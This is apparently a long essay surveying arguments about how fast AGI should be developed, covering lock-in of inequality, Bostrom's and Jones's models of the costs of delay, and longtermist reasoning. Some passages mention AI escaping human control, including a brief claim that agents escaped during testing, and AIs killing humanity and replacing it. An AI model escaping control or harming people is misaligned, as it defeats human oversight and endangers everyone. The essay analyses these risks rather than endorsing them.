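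Income inequality could also become hard to undo because investors can move their money to countries with lower taxes. While democracy lasts, a government could tax capital and pay everyone an income from it. Trammell and Patel note that this should be easier after full automation, because high pay would no longer be needed to encourage work. But the higher returns are, the faster capital can move. If returns are 5 per cent a year and an investor with equal holdings in two countries puts all new investment in the one with lower taxes, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after a little over eight years. If returns are 100 per cent, this will take less than a year. Delay in agreeing on a tax would therefore make agreement harder, because a country that attracted most of the world's capital could soon be too rich and strong for others to pressure.

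The two worries also overlap in a way that doesn't require lock-in. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI's present social and political harms can make other existential risks worse. For example, a government that has lost the public's trust would find it harder to respond to a pandemic or agree with a rival on safety rules.

### Why do people with this fear disagree about pace?

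Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the teaching and research group fast.ai, fears that measures against catastrophe will create the tyranny they are meant to prevent. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he argues that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably fail or backfire and would concentrate power. Only licensed companies and the agencies supervising them would have access to the full abilities of the best models, and their advantage over everyone else would grow as AI became more powerful. Howard prefers to regulate harmful uses, keep models open and consult widely, so that society can learn to defend itself. Two months earlier, he, Narayanan and the philosopher Seth Lazar had argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that the greatest risks of technology have historically come from the people who control it.

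Howard objects to gatekeepers, so his argument applies fully only to a slowdown that relies on them. It would apply less to limits that bound every laboratory equally, including government ones, though somebody would still have to enforce those limits. He also admits he is unsure, and describes the balance between defending society and letting it defend itself as delicate.

Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, is readier to argue for speed. He founded SingularityNET in 2017 to develop AI on a decentralised network that no single company or government owns. In May 2023 he told the news agency AFP that researchers should not pause, because the language models of the time couldn't do the many-step reasoning that science requires, and because nobody had banned the internet for spreading misinformation. The first argument is weaker now. He also said that AI could make perhaps 80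 per cent of jobs obsolete. He welcomed this because people could find better things to do than work for a living, but admitted that he didn't know how to solve the social problems of the transition. Most of the danger in the first two mechanisms lies in that transition. Decentralised ownership could help with it, but only if decentralised systems kept up with those of companies that spend billions on training.

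Other people who fear concentrated power think the rush to develop AI causes it. In *The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI* (2025), an editorial in *Science*, the AI governance researcher Chinasa Okolo argues for replacing unrestrained acceleration with development that is more equitable, sustainable and accountable to the public. She has also criticised rich countries and companies for dominating the rules. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe a cycle in which countries with less education and infrastructure stay dependent on others' technology and have little say over it. Brookings' *AI is not Africa's savior* adds that companies have a commercial reason to exaggerate what AI will do for the continent, and cites a claim made at a summit that AGI would arrive by the end of 2025. From this point of view,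 faster progress delivers products that Africans had no part in choosing. The AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* describes investment in AI as a way of hoarding power for the few.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, oppose building AGI at any speed. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they argue that engineers can test a system with a defined purpose, such as reading X-rays, but can't properly test one that is supposed to do everything. They trace the ambition to build AGI to a group of ideologies with roots in twentieth-century eugenics, and say that talk of safety and benefiting humanity helps AGI companies gain power and avoid responsibility. This history is relevant to some developers' motives, but it can't show whether AGI would work or do harm. The argument about testing is stronger, and it resembles Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that developers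 can't safely test a superintelligence in advance. Gebru and Torres want researchers to work on well-defined tasks instead, so a pause followed by a return to AGI would not satisfy them.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) also want the field to stop treating AGI as its guiding goal, partly because pursuing that goal excludes many people from deciding what AI should be for.

The economist Daron Acemoglu makes a narrower case. In *Power and Progress* (2023), he and Simon Johnson argue that new technology has often enriched its owners long before it helped workers, and that the outcome depended on whether workers had enough power to influence its use. They want AI to make workers more useful rather than replace them. Acemoglu doesn't assume that superintelligence is near. In 2024 he estimated that AI would raise American productivity by no more than about 0.7 per cent in total over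 ten years.

Acemoglu and Todd Lensman also built a model of how quickly firms should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. Society learns about the harm over time, but some firms can't switch back once they have adopted the technology. Waiting is valuable because it keeps the old methods available until people know more. If the possible damage grows with the technology's benefits, a more productive technology should spread *more slowly*, since a mistake would do more damage. This supports slower deployment but has little direct bearing on how fast laboratories should improve their models.

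Trammell and Patel consider it hopeless to steer technology so that the economy always needs human labour, and they may be right about the very long run. But Acemoglu's approach could still keep workers influential for a few decades, and voters might decide who owns the machines during that time.

Much of the dispute over pace is about who would control AI during a slowdown. Howard expects a few licensed companies to extend their lead because the law would keep competitors out. Okolo and Acemoglu expect the same companies to do so if nobody restrains them. Howard's prediction is plausible if only the largest firms could afford a licence, and Okolo and Acemoglu's if companies race with no rules.

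### Is it really the greater danger?

Societies have reduced inequality before, which is a clear reason to doubt that it is the greater danger. Piketty and Emmanuel Saez estimate that the richest 1 per cent of Americans received less than half as large a share of income in the 1970s as in the late 1920s. That share has since risen again, but voters can still do something about it. Extinction would be permanent, so it would plainly be worse if the two dangers were equally likely and the inequality were of the ordinary kind.

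People who put unequal access first can answer that lock-in would be irreversible too and may be more likely. Let *m* be the chance that AI escapes human control and causes an existential catastrophe, and let *c* be the chance that a small group locks in its power if AI stays under human control. The overall chance of lock-in is then (1 − *m*) × *c*. To show that this is greater than *m*, they need to show that *c* is greater than *m*/(1 − *m*).

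- If *m* is 5 per cent, the median in the survey of AI researchers, *c* must exceed 5.3 per cent.
- If *m* is 20 per cent, the top of Hinton's range, *c* must exceed 25 per cent.
- If *m* is 50 per cent or more, lock-in cannot be the likelier outcome.

Both numbers rest mostly on judgement, but the calculation shows why someone who expects alignment to go well should worry more about who gives the orders. Yudkowsky and Soares, who think *m* is close to one, believe it hardly matters who owns a superintelligence. Gradual disempowerment doesn't fit fully into either category, because people could lose influence to obedient systems first and to disobedient ones later. Kulveit and colleagues stress that aligning each system with its developer's intentions would not be enough to prevent it.

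The calculation also treats the two outcomes as equally bad. Extinction would be far worse than a permanent oligarchy that let most people live well, but a permanently cruel oligarchy could be worse than extinction. Some effects on income will probably occur even without lock-in, and they are much more likely than either catastrophe. Unequal access is therefore the greater danger if judged by likelihood alone, but it could be as severe as extinction only if people lost the ability to change their situation. The evidence that AI could cause this consists of arguments about mechanisms, not observed cases.

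### Does fear of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics often add that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is already hurting. For this reason, a 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged readers to stop talking about a future AI doomsday. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that people can care about both short-term and long-term risks, and should examine how they are connected.

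Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, then asked how worried participants were about various dangers. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. People were also much more concerned about immediate harms to begin with.

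This is good evidence against the idea that each person has a fixed amount of worry, but it doesn't rule out distraction elsewhere. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention, and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions some of the proposed links. Critics say, for instance, that talk of extinction attracts investment to AI, but it is simpler to suppose that ChatGPT attracted the investment and that the boom then made people worry about extinction. Unlike a participant reading a headline, though, a ministry has to divide a fixed staff, and if it assigns eight of its ten AI specialists to extinction, it has only two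 left for everything else.

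## What does delay cost people alive today, and who pays?

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and the effects of old age. People who favour speed hope AI could prevent these deaths, and the harms AI does today are small by comparison. If AGI would lead to cures, delaying it would also mean more deaths, and anyone who argues for slowing down has to count them.

### A break-even calculation

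At that rate, 62 million people die each year, or about 0.75 per cent of humanity. If AGI would end all these deaths as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would mean the deaths of 0.75 per cent of the people now alive. Extinction would kill everyone, so each percentage point of extinction risk means the loss of 1 per cent of them on average. Counting only present lives, a year's delay would save as many people as it lost if it cut the risk by about 0.75 percentage points. The wait would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from 10 per cent to 9, but not if it cut it only to 9.5.

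The exact figure is slightly lower, because the people who die during the wait would have lived only if the launch had gone well. If the risk is 5 per cent, a year of safety work would have to cut it by about 0.7 percentage points, or a seventh, to break even. If the risk is 20 per cent, a cut of 0.6 points, or 3 per cent of the risk, would be enough.

The calculation makes several assumptions:

- AGI would prevent every death, including deaths from old age.
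- Everyone would get the treatments, in rich and poor countries alike.
- All deaths count equally, whether the person is 5 or 95.
- Future generations don't count.
- A year's delay has no other effects, good or bad.

Delaying AGI by a year would lead to about the same number of extra deaths whether cures reached everybody immediately or over ten years, because the delay would push each step of the rollout back by a year. The number depends more on the share of deaths that AGI would eventually prevent. If AGI prevented half of deaths rather than all of them, the cut in existential risk needed to justify the delay would also halve.

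Counting years of life instead of deaths can make a bigger difference. Suppose AGI cured diseases but did nothing about ageing, so that a typical person who would have died this year gained ten years. The average person would lose about 40 years to extinction. The break-even cut in extinction risk would then be about 0.2 percentage points, so a delay that reduced the risk by much less would still be worthwhile.

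In *The costs of caution*, Cotra and Piper explain why AGI might prevent so many deaths. Tens of thousands of scientists, engineers and policymakers now work on problems such as disease and poverty. Once an AI could do biomedical research better than the best people, a company could run hundreds of millions of copies of it. They argue that someone who expects a cure for cancer by 2200 should expect a good chance of one within years of such an AI being built. But more researchers can't speed up everything. Scientists designed the Covid-19 vaccines quickly, but testing, making and distributing them took much longer. A trial of a drug against ageing might have to run for decades.

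In their essay, Cotra and Piper respond to a critic of a proposed moratorium who asked people to think of patients too ill to wait it out. They take this concern seriously, mentioning grandparents in their nineties for whom faster AI might be the best hope of living beyond the next few years. They still argue for slowing down, because humanity could not recover from the worst outcome.

### The case for risky surgery

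Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates the effects of delay in far more detail and reaches a conclusion more favourable to speed. He adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. This surprised many readers, because his best-known work is about the enormous number of people who might live in the future. He leaves those people out here to see what follows for everyone else, and does not claim that the person-affecting view is right overall. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* defends a similar focus on the near term, on the grounds that nobody can predict very distant effects.

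Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, and building superintelligence to a risky operation. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the danger grows daily. Whether to operate depends on the odds, on how good life would be afterwards, and on whether a better surgeon might soon be available. Bostrom thinks critics are wrong to compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, because a person who declines to play is safe, whereas everyone alive today will die if nothing changes.

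His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He assumes that a successful launch would permanently give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. At that rate, about 0.07 per cent a year, people would live another 1,400 years on average. Launching with a risk *x* of killing everyone therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 per cent.

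The general rule is that launching increases expected life, adjusted for its quality, if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly chance of dying before AGI and *m*₁ is the yearly chance after a successful launch, while *q*₀ and *q*₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after. If AGI raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33 per cent. If life also became twice as good, the limit would be 67 per cent.

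The 97 per cent figure marks the level of risk at which average life expectancy stops rising, not the level people ought to accept, and Bostrom builds more cautious models from it. It also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. If people value each year 3 per cent less than the one before, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 present ones and 40 are worth about 18, so the limit falls to 44 per cent.

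### How long should the patient wait?

People can also wait for the operation to become safer. In Bostrom's timing model, safety work removes a fixed proportion of the remaining risk each year while people go on dying. The table, from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives the wait that maximises life expectancy.

| Yearly cut in AI risk | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
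|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits make sense when the initial risk is high and safety work progresses at a moderate pace. Very fast work is finished early, and very slow work usually isn't worth waiting for.

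The rule behind these numbers resembles the earlier one for humanity's survival, *p* = *h*/(*h* + *s*). Launch is best when the AI risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *k*), where *k* is the rate at which safety work reduces it (about 0.105 for a cut of 10 per cent a year). This rule differs mainly in counting individual deaths against waiting, as well as catastrophes that end humanity. Individual deaths are far more common, so the waits are shorter and the AI risk accepted at launch is higher. If safety work cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, it is best to launch when the chance of killing everyone is still 19 per cent.

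However, the model exaggerates the harm from a short delay. It turns 40 remaining years into a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying, or 2.5 per cent a year, but only about 0.75 per cent of people actually die each year, because most of the world's population is young. This doesn't affect the 97 per cent limit, which depends only on life expectancy, but it makes a large difference to the timing. If the initial risk is 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, using the actual death rate raises the best wait from eight months to about 11 years, and the risk at launch falls to 6 per cent. The true best wait is slightly shorter, since people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. If the initial risk were 5 per cent, immediate launch would still be best, though only just.

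Bostrom tests other changes to the model. The next table shows how they alter the best wait when safety work cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year.

| Assumptions | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Each future year counts 3% less | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| The same, and life after AGI is twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| The same, and people dislike gambling with their lives | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

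Discounting makes the distant benefits of success less attractive but barely reduces the weight of dying soon, so it favours waiting. A better life after AGI is a reason to launch sooner, because waiting postpones it. The last row assumes that people value the first extra decade of life more than the hundredth, which is why most would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Even these cautious people would launch while the risk was still high. In the 50 per cent case, they would wait 8.4 years and then accept a 21 per cent chance of disaster.

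### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom sums up his practical conclusion as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning fast progress towards AGI and then a short pause before deploying it. He expects safety researchers to learn much more once they have the actual system, because they could test it under controlled conditions, correct its faults directly and perhaps use it to help with the work. Progress on safety would slow again once they had solved the easier problems.

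In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away, and safety work until then removes 5 per cent of the remaining risk each year, or 23 per cent in total. Once the system exists, researchers reduce the risk at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for nearly four months and 25 per cent for the following year. In those 1.3 years, they would remove about 48 per cent of the remaining risk, twice the share removed in the five years before. If the initial risk is 20 per cent, the best pause lasts about nine months. If developers could also choose how quickly to reach AGI, they would do best to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. With an initial risk of 80 per cent, they should not speed up, and should pause for about two years.

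Amodei also thinks researchers learn more from better systems. But Bostrom assumes the burst of rapid progress in his model, and the advice to hurry depends on that assumption. The model also puts all the danger at launch, although an AGI could escape during testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Bostrom lists many ways a real pause could go wrong.

A fixed pause is also a crude plan if researchers can learn how dangerous a system is. In another version of Bostrom's model, they test the system each time they have cut the risk by a fifth, and launch only when the results are good enough. These tests are useful only if bad results can stop a launch. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 per cent to 17. In another scenario, good results make further waiting unnecessary, so testing shortens the pause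 from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the risk.

### Who loses most from waiting?

How much delay harms people depends on how long they have left to live. Suppose AGI would add 20 years to the life of anyone it didn't kill. Someone with five years left could accept up to an 80 per cent risk of being killed without lowering their life expectancy, because a 20 per cent chance of living 25 years averages out to five. For someone with 60 years left, the limit would be 25 per cent. If AGI would add 1,400 years, both could accept a very high risk, but the younger person could more easily wait for the risk to fall.

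Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should, other things being equal, prefer an earlier launch of AGI. Old and sick people may not live to see a later one. Poor people have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it brings abundance. He combines this with prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. A government that gave extra weight to the worst off would then want AGI sooner than one that counted everyone equally.

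People in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, and so less time to wait for AGI, which strengthens Bostrom's argument. They are younger on average, but Bostrom says this only partly makes up for their shorter lives.

It would be weaker if people gained little from living beyond about 70. The young would then have the most to lose from a failed launch, since they hadn't yet had a full life, while the old would have little to gain from a successful one. Bostrom rejects this view. He argues that old age often seems unattractive only because of illness and loneliness, which AGI might relieve. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health during the rest, which suggests that people in poor health still value their time.

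Government ministers and company directors are rarely very old, very sick or poor, so they may find waiting easier than the people they decide for. Bostrom notes that if people who can easily wait always made the decision, they might keep postponing the launch. But he also accepts that old people may prefer to wait for their grandchildren's sake, while young people who want more time with their parents have a reason to want an earlier launch. He thinks these two effects roughly cancel out.

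### What if only some people get the treatment?

The prioritarian argument depends on the worst off sharing in the benefits. Bostrom acknowledges that the country leading in AGI might gain more than others and that people who took part in a successful launch might make huge profits. But he leaves the question of who benefits outside the scope of his paper.

As an illustration, suppose that a share *a* of people would get the 1,400-year lives and everyone else would still have 40 years left. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 1,400*a* + 40(1 − *a*). Launching would raise the average only if the risk were below

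1 − 40/(1,400*a* + 40(1 − *a*))

The last column of the table applies the same change to Bostrom's timing model, with an initial risk of 20 per cent and a yearly cut of 10 per cent.

| Share who get long lives | Average years left after success | Highest risk that raises the average | Best wait for the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,400 | 97% | 8 months |
| 50% | 720 | 94% | 11 months |
| 10% | 176 | 77% | 2.8 years |
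| 1% | 54 | 25% | 13.4 years |

Average life expectancy can rise even when most people lose years. If a tenth of people get the treatment and the launch carries a 50 per cent risk, the average rises from 40 years to 88, but for the other nine-tenths it falls from 40 to 20. People who are left out face the same danger and gain no years, so on this measure they should accept no risk, however long safety work takes. If they are mostly poor, a prioritarian should give their objection extra weight and therefore favour delay rather than speed.

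These numbers assume permanent exclusion. Late access is much less serious if the eventual gain is this large. Suppose the treatment reached a poor country 20 years after a rich one. At Bostrom's death rate, about 61 per cent of the poor country's people would live to receive it. Average life expectancy there would still be about 865 years, and the highest acceptable risk would be 95 per cent. But two-fifths of the people would die before the treatment arrived, having borne the same danger as everyone else.

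Experience suggests that access would be both late and incomplete. People still die of diseases that doctors have known how to cure for decades, because they can't afford treatment or they live too far from a clinic. Comin and Mestieri found that earlier technologies also spread incompletely. A cheap pill against ageing might spread like a vaccine, but a treatment that needed a specialist hospital might not. AGI could also make hospitals cheaper to run, but its owners or governments would have to decide to build them.

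The table includes only gains from longer life, but people without the treatment might still benefit from cheaper food or better schools. How much risk those benefits would justify depends on how much difference extra income makes.

### How much is economic growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises consumption per person by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of ending humanity. He argues that people should keep using it until the danger outweighs the growth.

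Jones measures the danger by how much people would pay for an extra year of life. He estimates this at about $250,000 for an average American, roughly six times their yearly consumption. This multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to live for and value another dollar less. In his model, people should stop using the AI when the multiple reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is ten here.

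How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the previous one, so well-being approaches a limit as income grows.

| γ | What each doubling of income adds | Best time to use the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
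|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same as the last | 40 years | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | Half as much as the last | 4.5 years | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | A quarter as much as the last | 2.4 years | 1.27 | 2% |

A small change in an assumption about the value of money changes the gamble with humanity from one in three to one in 25. The risk estimate matters just as much. If the AI carries a 2 per cent yearly risk, the growth rate divided by the risk is five, below the starting value of six, so people shouldn't use the AI at all in any of the three cases. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

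If γ is 2, Jones finds that people should accept a one-off extinction risk of only about 7 per cent, even in exchange for infinite wealth. On Jones's scale, the average American's well-being is 6 and the maximum is 7. Jumping straight to 7 would be worth a one-in-seven chance of death if incomes would otherwise stay where they are. But ordinary growth would eventually provide half of the gain anyway, so the acceptable risk is about half that.

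In Jones's model, the case for accepting a large risk depends far more on medicine that lengthens lives than on greater wealth. If AI also halves the yearly death rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, life expectancy doubles from 100 years to 200. With growth of 10 per cent, the highest one-off risk of extinction worth taking then rises from 4.9 to 29 per cent if γ is 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 per cent if γ is 3. This is because more wealth adds little to a rich person's life, whereas an extra year is worth about as much as a year that extinction would take away.

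He also points out that poor people should be more willing to accept the risk, since extra income does more for them. If γ is 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only 2.5 times their yearly consumption. That person would want to use even the AI with the 2 per cent yearly risk, which the average American would reject. This agrees with Bostrom's argument about the poor and has the same gap, because the model assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. If most of the growth went to the owners of AI, as Trammell and Patel fear, poor people would be accepting the risk for a small share of the benefit.

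Jones's model leaves out spending on safety and the option of waiting until AI is less dangerous. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024) adds an option to pause. After correcting an error in his code in 2025, Houlden reported that pausing first is best for some parameter values.

### What the averages leave out

Both models treat a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of people, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Jones notes that many people don't see these as equally bad, and that their view would lower the acceptable risk. In Bostrom's simplest model, a launch with just under a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone would count as an improvement, and so would a policy of killing just under 97 per cent of people to give the survivors 1,400 years each. Hardly anyone would defend that policy, even though, unlike extinction, it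 would leave some people alive to have descendants. A higher average is therefore a poor guide to what is acceptable when the losses are this large.

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that the argument leaves out people's own wishes. He thinks most people would reject the whole idea if asked what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000. They may care about their country or their descendants, or simply not want the world to end. Jan Kulveit makes a similar point in a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and adds that some people want to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom replied that AI might help by explaining things better, and that an incomplete view can still be worth working out as part of a more plausible one.

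Häggström also criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. A surgeon asks the patient before operating, but a company that launches superintelligence would risk everyone's life without asking. Häggström accepts that requiring unanimity would amount to a ban, so he proposes requiring the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. That seems fair for an act that could kill everyone, but it doesn't settle the conflict Bostrom describes. Most voters have decades left to live, and they could outvote the dying people who want to take the chance and impose a delay those people hadn't consented to.

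Another commenter applied the reasoning to earlier generations, who were mortal too. Under the simplest model, they should have risked human extinction on any project with more than a 3 per cent chance of giving them 1,400-year lives. If each generation had found and tried such a project, humanity would almost certainly have died out long ago. Bostrom's more cautious models would have allowed fewer of these gambles, but they also give no weight to people born later.

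### Could narrower AI deliver the cures?

The surgery comparison assumes that no safer treatment is available. Some people who want to slow down AGI reply that medicine doesn't need AGI. AI already helps scientists predict protein shapes, search for drugs and read medical images. Companies could keep improving these tools while delaying AGI, so patients would lose less from the wait.

In Jones's model, if narrower AI halved the death rate before AGI arrived, AGI would add only faster growth. With γ at 2, the highest extinction risk worth taking for AGI would then drop from 29 per cent to about 4 per cent. In Bostrom's timing model, halving the death rate would lengthen the best wait from eight months to between six and seven years, again assuming a 20 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year.

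Bostrom accepts that a medical breakthrough would justify waiting longer. In his example, if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years even without AGI, they could put off AGI for 50 years with fewer deaths than a ten-year wait would cause today. He doubts that such a breakthrough will come soon from systems short of AGI, since new treatments need long trials and then more time to reach most patients. AGI's treatments would face many of the same obstacles, however, and the more these obstacles hold medicine back, the less AGI adds to what narrower tools can do.

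Narrow AI tools can still be dangerous, since one built to discover drugs could also help somebody design toxins. Tools for reading scans or planning trials carry much less of this risk. Nobody knows how much of the gain they could deliver, but in both models each death they prevented would make waiting for AGI less harmful.

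## How does the answer change if future generations count?

The people alive today are a tiny fraction of those who could live if humanity survives. On the impersonal view, those possible people count too, and the worst thing about extinction is that none of them would exist. Someone who accepts this view should care much less about how soon AGI arrives and much more about whether humanity survives its arrival. But AIs might have valuable lives after people were gone, and some objections to gambling with everyone's life don't depend on how many lives are at stake.

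### One percentage point against ten million years

Bostrom (2003) opens *Astronomical Waste* with what looks like an argument for haste. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, and an advanced civilisation could use it to support enormous numbers of happy lives. He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once. Every century of delay in settling the supercluster would then mean losing about that many lives, or more than ten trillion a second.

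The estimated loss from delay is larger still if people could exist as computer programs. Bostrom estimates that machinery around one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer. Each star could therefore support 10²⁵ minds, and each second of delay would lose about 10²⁹ lives. Bostrom called this loss from delay "astronomical waste", but writers now mostly use the phrase for the loss from extinction, as the reference entry *Astronomical waste* notes.

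Bostrom concludes that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, even though these figures seem to make speed more important than almost anything else. His reason is that extinction would lose the whole future, while delay would lose only the beginning. Suppose humanity could use the stars for a billion years. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then save, on average, 1 per cent of those years' worth of lives, as much as a delay of ten million years would lose. Because galaxies last for billions of years, he says the reduction in risk is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

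The size of the population doesn't affect this comparison, because it multiplies both sides. The argument also doesn't depend on space travel, which may be impossible. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* puts the typical lifespan of a species at roughly a million years. If humanity lasted that long and never left Earth, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would still be worth 10,000 years of delay.

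Suppose a ten-year pause would cut the risk from AGI from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. If AGI would have ended all deaths, the pause would do people alive today far more harm than good, because about 7.5 per cent of them would die during the wait. But if future generations count, the benefit of the same pause is a million times the harm of the delay, on Bostrom's billion-year reckoning.

None of this favours waiting forever, because delay helps only if it lowers the total risk of extinction, not just the risk from AI. Someone who accepts this argument should therefore use something close to the earlier calculation that counted only humanity's survival, in which the best wait ranged from 46 years to none. If they think waiting raises the total risk, they should want speed as strongly as others want delay.

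### What the argument assumes

Bostrom addresses his argument mainly to total utilitarians, who want to maximise the sum of well-being across all lives and so value creating a happy life as well as improving an existing one. He says other views can reach the same conclusion if they don't give a person's welfare less weight because many other people are also happy or because it comes later.

He thinks discounting the future would do no harm only if the rate were very low. At 3 per cent a year, each year of delay loses about 3 per cent of the future's value, so reducing risk by one percentage point justifies only about four months of delay. At 0.0001 per cent a year, it justifies 10,000 years. Ord rejects this kind of discounting. He cites experiments in which people were roughly indifferent to when others, including future generations, received a benefit, even though people may be impatient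 for their own rewards.

Bostrom's essay also considers the person-affecting view. If no living person would survive to enjoy the distant future, extinction would shorten the lives of the six billion people then alive by about 40 years each. He regarded that as a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty or disease, which made preventing it very important but not overriding. But he also thought it rash to put the chance that some living people would survive that long below about 1 per cent, and those who did might gain billions of years of life. People would have to stay alive to benefit, so he concluded that someone with this view should give weight to speed. His 2026 model of the best time to launch superintelligence develops this idea.

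The total view has alarming implications. Bostrom claimed in 2013 that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. Häggström wrote in 2016 that he would feel extremely uneasy if politicians took this literally. A government that did could sacrifice a hundred million people for a reduction in risk too small to measure. Häggström also criticises the 2026 paper for leaving out future generations, so he wants them to count, but not to outweigh everything else.

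### Does bringing progress forward have lasting value?

In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord imagines a burst of progress that puts the whole of civilisation, from medicine to moral norms, permanently a year ahead. Humanity will end one day, and Ord thinks the value of the burst depends on whether it also brings that end forward. He considers this an important omission from the usual argument for progress, which is that if life generally improves over time, the burst will generally make later years better than they would have been.

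Let *v*₀ be the value of a year at today's level, *v*ₑ the value of a year at the level humanity reaches at the end, and *t* the number of years by which progress moves forward. Ord's approximations are:

- If the date of the end stays fixed, the gain is (*v*ₑ − *v*₀) × *t*.
- If the end moves forward with everything else, the loss is *v*₀ × *t*.

An asteroid or the death of the sun would come on the same date however advanced people were. If progress jumped ahead by a year, humanity would skip a year at today's level and gain one at the final level. But if people destroy themselves with a technology they invent, such as an AGI that kills everyone, faster progress brings the end forward too, so they skip a year and get nothing in return. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

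Ord doesn't say which kind of ending is more likely, and he stresses that he isn't calling progress bad. His formulas give only a weak argument for slowing down. Suppose a year at the final level is worth ten of today's. Moving progress forward by a year would gain nine of today's years if the end date stayed fixed, and lose one if the end also came a year earlier. On average, this would be worthwhile as long as the chance of the earlier end was below 90 per cent. If civilisation declined before its end, the final level could be lower than today's, and then there would be no gain in either case.

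Both effects are tiny compared with any change in the risk itself. Ord calculates that if humanity could last a million years, advancing progress by a year would be worth about as much as raising humanity's chance of surviving present dangers by one in a million. He thinks raising the chance of survival by that much would be much easier.

Ord also accepts that an advance could be good if skipping a year let people avoid some danger, which is close to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for faster growth. With a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, avoiding one year of that risk would be worth about 1,000 years of a million-year future. But that gain would disappear if hurrying raised the risk from AGI by 0.1 percentage points. For someone who counts future generations, the pace of development therefore matters mostly because it affects the chance of catastrophe.

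Slowing only AI would also differ from delaying everything, because medicine, law and moral debate would continue. Ord says his argument may support speeding up moral and institutional progress and perhaps even delaying technology. Making moral progress first would matter especially if AGI allowed somebody to make humanity's values permanent, since any earlier improvement in them would then last.

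### Would human extinction empty the future?

Bostrom defines existential risk partly as the premature extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life". *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) quotes his definition but deliberately refers to humanity instead. If AIs killed everyone and then built a flourishing civilisation, that might not be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's wording.

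Some effective altruists challenge the standard case for delay by arguing that AIs that replaced humanity might settle the galaxy themselves, whereas an asteroid that sterilised the Earth would end everything of value here. Utilitarians add up well-being regardless of who has it, so they shouldn't care whether the galaxy's inhabitants are human. If AIs could have good lives, each percentage point of risk to humanity would not mean losing ten million years' worth of value.

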